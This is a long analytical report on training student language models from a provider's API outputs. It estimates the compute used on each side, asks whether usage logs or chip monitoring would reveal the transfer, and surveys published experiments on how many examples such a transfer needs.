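# Distillation through API queries: can a provider's usage logs show a capability transfer that compute monitoring misses?

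## How distillation through an API works and who can see it

Distillation means training one AI model, the student model, on the outputs of another, the teacher model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest language models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers. A customer can save those answers and use them to train a student model. The provider is the company that runs the teacher model and sells access to it, and the student developer is the organisation that trains the student model.

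*What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) traces the public dispute over distillation to early 2025, when OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling the model behind ChatGPT. The dispute also matters for plans to track AI development, which rely heavily on counting chips and the computation they perform. A developer training a student model through an API gets part of what it needs from computation on someone else's chips. The API provider, however, has handled every query and may have kept a record of it.

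### One distillation, step by step

Suppose a developer has a middling model and wants it to get better at finding faults in database code. Its staff start by writing prompts: pieces of broken code, each with a request to find the error. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts the usual size of such collections at around a million prompts and says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. (Lambert has worked on Olmo 3, an openly published model, and writes regularly on how developers train theirs.)

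A script then sends each prompt to the teacher and saves the answer. A query and its answer together are called an exchange. The provider records exchanges in its usage log, which may hold their text or only metadata such as account, time, network address and payment method. Next, the developer runs the corrected code and discards answers that fail, along with duplicates and refusals.

The surviving pairs go into supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example questions and answers. For each prompt $x$ with the teacher's answer $y$, the training program adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ so as to lower

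$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student would itself write $y$ in reply to $x$. The loss falls as the teacher's wording becomes more probable for the student. Last, the developer tests the student on prompts that it kept out of training, and if the scores disappoint it goes back for more exchanges.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) follows this recipe on a small scale, with 4,000 teacher answers and a student that receives only text from the teacher. A commercial developer would still have most of its work left after this step. Lambert describes the fine-tuned student as the start of a long process that involves more data, more filtering and much more training before the model competes with the best open models.

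### Full probabilities and plain text

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning, which was training a student model on all the probabilities a teacher model computes. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) dealt with image and speech recognisers, but the same principle applies: the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers contain information. A network may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck and a far smaller one of showing a carrot, and the student can learn something from the ratio about which things resemble each other.

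A confident teacher pushes such probabilities so close to zero that a student hardly notices them, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them first. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for answer $i$, the student's target is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

and a "temperature" $T$ above 1 brings the small values up to a size worth learning from. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's flattened probabilities, it made 74. In another run the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one offset in the student's output, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for the other digits had shown it what a 3 looks like.

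An API customer usually doesn't see the teacher model's probabilities. Suppose the teacher, asked for the capital of Australia, assigns a 95% probability to Canberra, 4% to Sydney and the remaining 1% to other places. The customer receives only the word "Canberra". Sending the same prompt repeatedly would slowly reveal the proportions, but an answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear only about once in a thousand responses.

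Researchers call training on the teacher's internals or probabilities white-box distillation, and training on its text alone black-box distillation. Both *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) and *SODA* (2026) treat the fine-tuning described above as the standard black-box method. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert derives it from the older method. To match the teacher over whole answers, the student would have to sum over every possible sequence of tokens, which no computer can do. Replacing that sum with a single answer written by the teacher gives the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Training on bought answers therefore uses the same arithmetic as training on answers written by human experts, and an observer who could see only the chips could not tell them apart.

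What an API returns depends on the provider and changes over time. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's API would return the probability of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. A user who later found these probabilities missing from newer models was told on Google's developer forum that the 3.X generation intentionally no longer returns them (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Users of OpenAI's forum found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token with reasoning switched off, while several later models gave errors for more than one (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*). A handful of alternatives covers only a small part of a model's vocabulary. Token-by-token matching also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, as Lambert notes, and models from different companies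 seldom do.

It would be a mistake to conclude that withholding probabilities prevents a transfer. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares methods on a student of 4 billion parameters and an open teacher of 30 billion, averaging their scores over four sets of competition mathematics:

| Training method | What the teacher supplies | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the student as it was) | nothing | 15.6% |
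| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | text | 17.3% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | probabilities | 32.8% |
| Grading the student's answers by criteria drawn from the teacher's | text | 45.9% |
| (The teacher itself) | | 56.5% |

The experiment covered one pair of models and one subject, but its best result came from text alone, once the experimenters stopped training the student to imitate that text.

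### The teacher as grader and task writer

The winning method in that comparison is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. This appeals to a student developer because the student model practices continuing from its own mistakes, which it can't do by training only on the teacher's answers. Lambert draws an analogy with a result on imitation learning, in which a pure imitator's accumulated error can grow with the square of an answer's length, but grows only in proportion to the length if a teacher corrects the imitator's own attempts.

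A simple program can often score answers in mathematics and code, but a person or a model has to judge an essay or a piece of advice. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a company using its own model as the judge. DeepSeek asked its earlier model V3 to compare pairs of candidate answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. It kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning.

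A teacher model can also write tasks for reinforcement learning, which uses large numbers of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists generating tens of thousands of unique tasks among the aims of the companies it accuses, along with collecting answers for direct training. The post also describes traffic that used Anthropic's model Claude as a grader.

Each use would look different in a usage log. If a developer wants answers, the log contains many long, careful replies. If the developer wants grades, the queries contain the student's own drafts, and each reply may be only a number. If the developer wants tasks, the log contains many questions written by the teacher, and the student may never train on any of the teacher's solutions. A detector built to recognise the first pattern could easily miss the other two.

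The amount of grading is uncertain. Lambert argues that Chinese companies do not use the strongest American models as graders during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much and help too little, and that the grading Anthropic reported was very small in scale. On this view, the models' answers matter more to distillers, especially answers that include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final reply. Closed APIs no longer return full traces, so some distillers try to extract them and others have turned to open models, whose traces anyone can read.

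### Where distillation is ordinary

Distillation began as a way to compress a group of models into one that was cheap enough to serve to the public. In a speech-recognition test by Hinton and colleagues, a single student model kept more than 80% of the accuracy improvement from averaging ten models. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. DeepSeek fine-tuned small models from the open Qwen and Llama families on some 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning generated by its R1 model, and released the resulting models for free. OpenAI has also sold distillation as a product. Its *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) describes how customers can test a small model, store a large model's answers, filter them, fine-tune the small model on them and test it again, all on OpenAI's platform.

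Rivals can also agree to distillation. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, drawing on reporting by The Information, says that Apple has full access to Google's Gemini in its own data centres and can distil smaller models from it. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* reports that Apple built its 2026 models with Gemini's help in this way. Apple says only that the models were "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and that the training material included synthetic data.

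The NSA, CISA and FBI distinguish legitimate distillation from abuse. Their joint advisory, quoted in Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026), calls distillation a "legitimate and useful technique" but condemns what the agencies describe as its industrial-scale abuse by Chinese companies. Wright observes that Anthropic, in its accusations, describes models as used "illicitly", not "illegally". *The distillation panic*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that the technique should be kept separate from jailbreaking, hacking and false identities, which are objectionable whatever the purpose. An investigator who proves that distillation took place therefore still needs to know whose model was the teacher and on what terms the student's developer had access to it.

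### Why chips became the thing to count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the usual case for compute monitoring, which means inferring what a developer is training from its chips, its data centres or its total FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy than data, algorithms and finished models, which are files. The largest AI computers are hard to hide because they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw as much power as a town. Chip owners can refuse access to anyone, a few companies control the key steps in making chips, and outsiders can measure how much arithmetic a chip can do. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. On this reasoning, a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations,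 and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that companies renting out chips keep records and verify how customers use the chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that compute is only a rough proxy for capability and that an unforeseen low-compute enhancement, which could plausibly be distillation, could change what a model can do. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for anyone who has money but too few chips. In favour of compute monitoring, the same essay adds that in large-scale reinforcement learning the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes up most of the computing. Anthropic likewise says that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips.

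### Three places to look

Distillation can leave a trace in the student developer's compute use. A monitor with good access, or a cloud company that rents out the chips, might notice the fine-tuning run if it is large enough, but neither would learn where the training text came from.

The provider's usage logs are much more direct evidence of the transfer, since they can contain the text that the student later trains on. A single exchange reveals little. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which any customer might send. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much more suspicious. But the filtering, the fine-tuning and usually the testing happen elsewhere, so the provider has to infer how the answers were used. Attributing suspicious traffic to a named organisation requires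 separate evidence. The provider also has logs only if it hosts the teacher. A developer who downloads an open model, or who runs a licensed one in its own data centre as Apple reportedly does, need not send the provider any queries.

The remaining place to look for evidence of distillation is the finished student model, which is also the only place outsiders can look, if the developer releases it. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text, in which such phrases recur. But the web also contains many chatbot transcripts, so a model can pick up the phrase there even if its developer never had an account with Anthropic.

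If distillation moves a large part of the work onto the provider's machines, the best evidence of a capability transfer may be in the provider's logs rather than on the student developer's chips. That depends on how much compute the student developer saves, how many exchanges it needs, and how reliably the provider can distinguish those exchanges from its ordinary business. Verification also requires evidence that a party has kept or broken an agreement, in a form that the other parties can accept. The provider competes with the developers it accuses, so a verifier would need a reason beyond the provider's word to rely on its logs.

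## Calculation: how much compute each side uses

Two rules of thumb are enough for a rough estimate of the computation that a distillation demands from the student developer and from the provider. A language model contains billions of parameters, and for every token that it reads or writes it performs about one multiplication and one addition with each of them. Generating text therefore costs about

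$$C_{\text{generate}} \approx 2ND$$

Training adds a backward pass, in which the program calculates how to change each parameter. That takes about twice as much arithmetic as reading the text did, so training costs about

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and $D$ is the number of tokens, including repeats when training goes through the same text more than once. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so $N$ counts only the active parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the arithmetic behind both rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the training rule to developers who must estimate their own compute. Both rules leave out the work of relating each token to the ones before it,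 which is a small share of the total when the model is large.

### Fine-tuning on bought answers

Suppose a student developer buys 800,000 answers of 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens in all, and fine-tunes a student of 32 billion parameters by going through them twice. (How many answers a useful transfer needs is a question for training experiments.) The cost is

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 6.4 \times 10^9) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

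DeepSeek trained its small distilled models on roughly 800,000 samples, which is a real case of nearly the same size. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, and each model went through them two or three times. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the same formula gives between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine-tuning run in the example is about 4,000 times smaller than that, about 40,000 times smaller than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the former US reporting rule, and about 40 times smaller than the 10²³ FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose.

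Converting FLOP into time on a chip requires an assumption about speed. Nvidia's H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes in its worked examples that training achieves half of a chip's maximum. At that rate, the run takes about 1,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one H100). Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 50%, and at 30% the run takes about 2,300 GPU-hours. Sixty-four H100s would finish in a day to a day and a half. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) based its cost estimates on April 2026 rental prices of $2.49 to $2.69 per GPU-hour. At those prices, the developer would pay between $3,400 and $6,200.

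### Generating the answers

The teacher generates those 6.4 billion tokens on the provider's chips. Providers seldom publish the size of their closed models, so any estimate of the compute used depends on a guess. If the teacher has 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek's V3 does, the rule gives 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹), or about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fifth of what the student developer uses for fine-tuning. If the teacher has 200 billion active parameters, the provider uses 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about as much as the student developer.

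This counts only the answers the developer keeps. If it keeps one answer in four, the provider's total is four times as high and the student developer's stays the same. Chips also tend to work much less efficiently when they generate text, because a model writes its tokens one after another. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create its fine-tuning data. By the formula, generating the 4.3 billion tokens in the finished set would take less than 2% of what the chips could have computed in that time at full speed. Discarded answers and slow generation probably explain most of the difference. So the provider may well use more chip time on a distillation than the student developer does, even when its FLOP count is lower.

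For a large provider this is still very little. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was generating around 100 billion tokens a day. The whole purchase in the example would have been about 6% of one day's output, or about 0.2% of each day's output if the developer had spread it over a month. Nobody at the provider would notice the distillation from the load on its chips.

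The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, already count some of this computation as the student's. A developer that trains on synthetic data from a non-public source should add the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded answers. It need not add the compute used to train the teacher, which is far larger. A customer who doesn't know the teacher's size can't estimate the generation compute to the 30% accuracy that the Commission expects, whereas the provider could do so easily. In the worked example, however, adding the generation compute would at most double or triple a figure that is thousands of times below the threshold.

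### What the base model costs

A student has to be a competent language model before anyone fine-tunes it. It gets there through pretraining, in which a developer trains a new model to predict trillions of tokens of general text. The result is a base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually complete figures for one: V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training rule gives

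$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses somewhat different formulas and arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip time is also consistent with the calculation. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. Performing the calculated FLOP in that time would mean running the chips at about 35% of their maximum 16-bit speed. This agreement doesn't prove that the numbers are correct. In the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, analysts calculated that the company's methods could reach the reported efficiency, but they could not confirm that it had used 2,048 H800s. They add that it is hard to tell from a finished model what hardware produced it.

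If V3 itself were the student in the example, the comparison would need no assumption about chips or parameters, because the same $6N$ applies to every token in both stages. Two passes over 6.4 billion tokens total 12.8 billion, a little under a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. DeepSeek did distil into V3 from one of its own R1 models, as part of a post-training stage that took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%.

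| Step | Whose chips | FLOP | Compared with V3's pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing 6.4 billion tokens (teacher with 37 billion active parameters) | Provider's | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% |
| Writing 6.4 billion tokens (teacher with 200 billion active parameters) | Provider's | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 0.08% |
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student, two passes | Student developer's | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
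| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | Base model developer's | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

These percentages measure arithmetic. A thousandth of the compute may supply much more than a thousandth of what the finished model can do.

### Where the trace moves to the provider and where it stays

For the fine-tuning step, the evidence does shift from the student developer's chips to the provider's logs. A compute monitor would have to detect 64 chips running for a day, while the provider has handled 800,000 exchanges.

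Pretraining doesn't shift in this way, because the student has to process every token it trains on, whoever wrote it. Even if a developer bought its entire pretraining corpus from a teacher, its own chips would still have to perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek says that pretraining V3 took just under two months on its cluster of 2,048 chips, and someone who monitors large clusters has a fair chance of noticing a run like that. With or without distillation, though, the run would fall below the reporting thresholds, since V3's total is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

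A developer can also skip pretraining by downloading an open base model, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models. The large computation then happened earlier, in another company's data centre. If a 32-billion-parameter base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the figure the Commission gives for one much smaller model, its pretraining took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as V3's. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should add this to its own total. But a monitor who watches the developer's chips sees only the 1,400 GPU-hours, and the company that published the base model may not know who downloaded it. The provider's log could then be the only record of the transfer made while it was happening.

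Buying answers also saves the developer some computation that the formulas don't capture. Good training text usually takes a long process of generating, checking and discarding, and a developer without access to a strong teacher has to run that process on its own or rented chips. The Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours to make synthetic data, according to Interconnects, and its fine-tuning set came to 20 billion tokens. Not all of those hours went into that set, and they were on different chips from DeepSeek's, but the total is of the same order as the 2.7 million GPU-hours of V3's pretraining. A developer that buys answers shifts much of this work to the provider.

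The argument over V3's price concerns the same omission. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it also excludes the cost of data that they say DeepSeek obtained by distillation. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 6.4 billion tokens in the example would cost $64,000, which is at least ten times the price of the fine-tuning run but only about 1% of DeepSeek's total. Doubling that total would take more than 500 billion tokens at the same price, while the agencies refer to "billions of tokens" across six companies. Their objection is stronger if the "true cost" includes what the American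 companies spent on developing the teachers.

### Whether distillation at scale needs advanced chips

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and concluded that export controls therefore limit distillation as well as ordinary training. It gives no compute figures, but it does give the number of exchanges it attributes to each company. Interconnects suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange as a plausible range. These numbers and the training rule are enough for a rough test of Anthropic's claim.

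The claim does not fit DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges, which would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than in the worked example. Even the full example doesn't need the newest hardware. The run would take about three days on 64 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, at the 300 trillion operations a second that the Commission assumes for each chip. Limits on bulk chip supply would hardly hinder a job of that size.

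It fits the larger campaigns somewhat better. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, or 130 to 325 billion tokens, again assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Training a student like V3 on all of them twice would take 32,000 to 81,000 H100-hours, or one to four days on a thousand H100s. A small company would struggle to find that many chips, but one that can pretrain its own base model already has them. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports the largest campaign that Anthropic has disclosed, with 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July 2026. If Alibaba trained a student like V3 once on every token, it would need between a tenth and a quarter of the compute used to pretrain V3. This is an upper limit, since developers discard many answers and software agents resend much of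 the same text with each query.

Reinforcement learning gives Anthropic's claim its best support. Generating the student's own attempts takes $2N$ per token, and training on them takes another $6N$. The total is only a third more per token than fine-tuning uses, but reinforcement learning involves far more tokens. In one DeepSeek experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, every training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could run to 32,768 tokens. If every attempt ran to that length, fewer than 600 steps would use as much compute as the entire fine-tuning run in the worked example. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a much larger model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, trained for more than 8,000 steps. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and another 41,000 for R1, compared with 5,000 used to create fine-tuning data. *Glasseek* (2026)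 reports the same imbalance for a search agent with 9 billion parameters, which took about 240 GPU-hours to fine-tune and about 1,536 to train with reinforcement learning.

A developer who buys tasks for reinforcement learning may therefore add few tokens to the provider's log while using a lot of compute on its own chips. Suppose the teacher writes 50,000 tasks of 2,000 tokens each. The log then contains 100 million tokens, a sixty-fourth of the amount in the worked example, but training on those tasks could take the student developer 100,000 chip-hours or more. Compute monitoring is more likely than the log to detect this use. This use may also become the more common one, since Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers shift effort to reinforcement learning.

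Others describe bought answers as a substitute for chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, presents using American models' output as a way to offset tightening curbs on chips. Anthropic itself, in a later policy paper, lists distillation alongside talent and export-control loopholes as reasons Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones. This is compatible with Anthropic's February claim if answers reduce the computation a developer needs but still leave a great deal of it to do.

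Recent reporting on two of the accused companies supports that reading. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. New US limits on renting advanced chips abroad could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. The newspaper relies on anonymous sources, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the account is accurate, Z.AI is short of both chips and answers from American models, and neither has made up for the lack of the other.

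## Training experiments: how many exchanges a transfer takes

The worked example assumed that the student developer buys 800,000 answers. A provider could notice a purchase of that size, and many of the campaigns that providers have reported were larger. A thousand answers would be harder to spot, because any customer with a script can collect that many in an afternoon, and plenty of honest customers do. How much a usage log can reveal therefore depends on how many exchanges a useful transfer takes. The training sets in published experiments range from a few hundred examples to more than a million.

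### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed that a university team could cheaply make a small model resemble a commercial one. The team used 175 human-written instructions with answers to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which produced 52,000 examples in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples. In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times, but the judges were the five student authors and the tasks were everyday ones such as writing emails.

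For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time without fine-tuning and 81% of the time after fine-tuning on the most data. Using a larger base model improved the test scores much more than adding data did.

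The same researchers had far more success with a narrow target. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on the broad mixture of conversations lowered its score to 15. Training it instead on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test raised its score to 27, closing almost two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

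Usage logs could also miss a transfer that relies on data like the broad mixture. Gudibande and colleagues collected it from conversations that ChatGPT users had already posted online, without querying OpenAI's API. OpenAI may well have had records of those conversations, but they would have been scattered among unrelated users' accounts.

### Reasoning from a thousand examples

By early 2025, researchers had much better base models and could see some teachers' full reasoning traces. DeepSeek fine-tuned six base models on its 800,000 samples. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, while its teacher, R1, scored 79.8%. Two other teams came close with about a thousandth of the data.

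In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. Qwen's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or 7 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $20 at April 2026 rental prices. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on 817 examples and reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1%.

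| Base model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (LIMO) | 817 | Several models, including DeepSeek-R1, and human experts | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1) | 1,000, selected | Gemini | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1) | 1,000, random | Gemini | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1) | 59,000 | Gemini | 26.7% | 53.3% |
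| Qwen2.5-32B (DeepSeek) | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 72.6% |

The first two rows start from the same untouched model, but its reported scores differ by ten points. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each question, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one. The test has 30 questions, so ten points is three questions, and small differences in this table mean little. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that training on 59,000 examples could score anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than training on their selected 1,000.

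The s1 experiment trained on a thousand exchanges but used many more to select them. The team sent Gemini about 59,000 questions, all of which would have appeared in Google's log, and then chose the thousand, partly by the length of Gemini's reasoning. The team also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade two Qwen models' attempts at the questions that survived an early filter. If each model tried each question once, the grading added roughly 100,000 exchanges to Anthropic's log. A developer who made only a thousand exchanges would have had no larger pool to select from. Training on a random thousand from the s1 pool raised the AIME score by ten points, compared with 23 for the selected thousand.

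LIMO is a better example of a small footprint. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and discarded nearly all of them, using existing models to identify the easy ones. Most of the models they name for this step, and for writing solutions, are open models that anyone can run on their own chips, so a closed provider's logs would have shown little or nothing of the work. If a developer selects its problems before querying the teacher, the number of exchanges can be close to the number of training examples.

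Both teams attribute their results to an ability that was already in the base model and that the examples brought out. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining included less high-quality material on mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. On MATH500, a broader set of competition problems, the scores were about 60% and 94.8%. This is the most informative control in either paper, because the fine-tuning data was identical and the outcome depended almost entirely on how the developer had trained the base model.

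### Where more data keeps helping

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion with a smaller student. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing one step of the data preparation at a time and usually training on 31,600 examples. Their final set of 1.2 million examples from the open model QwQ-32B raised the student's score from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, a test they had kept out of the earlier experiments. When they fine-tuned the same 7B model on LIMO's examples and an updated version of s1's, their own set did better across the range of sizes.

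Their successive releases show that quantity explains only part of the gain:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2025, 7B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% |

Between the last two rows, the training set grew by a fifth and the score rose by almost 15 points, but the team had also changed its questions and its teacher model. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scores higher on the tests.

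The studies disagree about how much the quality of individual answers matters. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades, and a student trained on the best grade beat one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers, and none helped significantly. A grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 set correct, but the student still learned from them. The student may be learning how to work through a problem, which it can pick up from a trace that ends in the wrong answer but hardly from a terse correct solution. The solutions that Ye and colleagues graded lowest mostly listed or abbreviated their steps, with little explanation or checking.

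Larger sets can also help when the base model is stronger. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student beat s1 by more than 22 points with 800 times as many examples, though it started from a slightly different version of Qwen2.5. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether anyone could match it with a thousand examples. If its starting score was near s1's 26.7%, s1 gained about half as much from its thousand selected examples.

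In specialist fields, a student model may need more examples before its gains level off. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that a student's score on a set of chemistry tasks rose from 19.3 with 50,000 examples to 32.5 with 360,000, or slightly less than five points per doubling of the data, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers trained the teacher themselves and kept only examples with correct answers, so a developer buying outputs from a general model might need more examples.

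### Coding agents

In 2026 much of this research moved to agents, models that work through a task over many steps by running commands, reading the results and trying again. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems. For each one, the agent must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Each training example is a trajectory, the complete record of one attempt.

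Small sets can help in this field too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier project, SWE-Gym, in which fewer than 500 successful trajectories improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 14 points. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used 1,800 trajectories, selected for the usefulness of each step as well as for success. Students trained on them solved up to 10.8 percentage points more problems than students trained on trajectories selected only for success, and the researchers repeated the comparison with two students and two teachers. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) extends LIMO's argument to agents, with the same condition that the base model must already have the relevant knowledge, in this case of code and tool use.

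Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, wanted a student that could do many kinds of agentic work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples and raised its average over seven tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. Their comparison with other training sets holds the base model fixed:

| Training examples | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average of seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
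| None | 29.1% | 7.5% | 22.8% |
| 18,000 | 51.0% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| 100,000 (OpenThoughts-Agent) | 54.0% | 26.2% | 44.8% |
| 264,000 | 41.9% | 25.1% | 40.9% |

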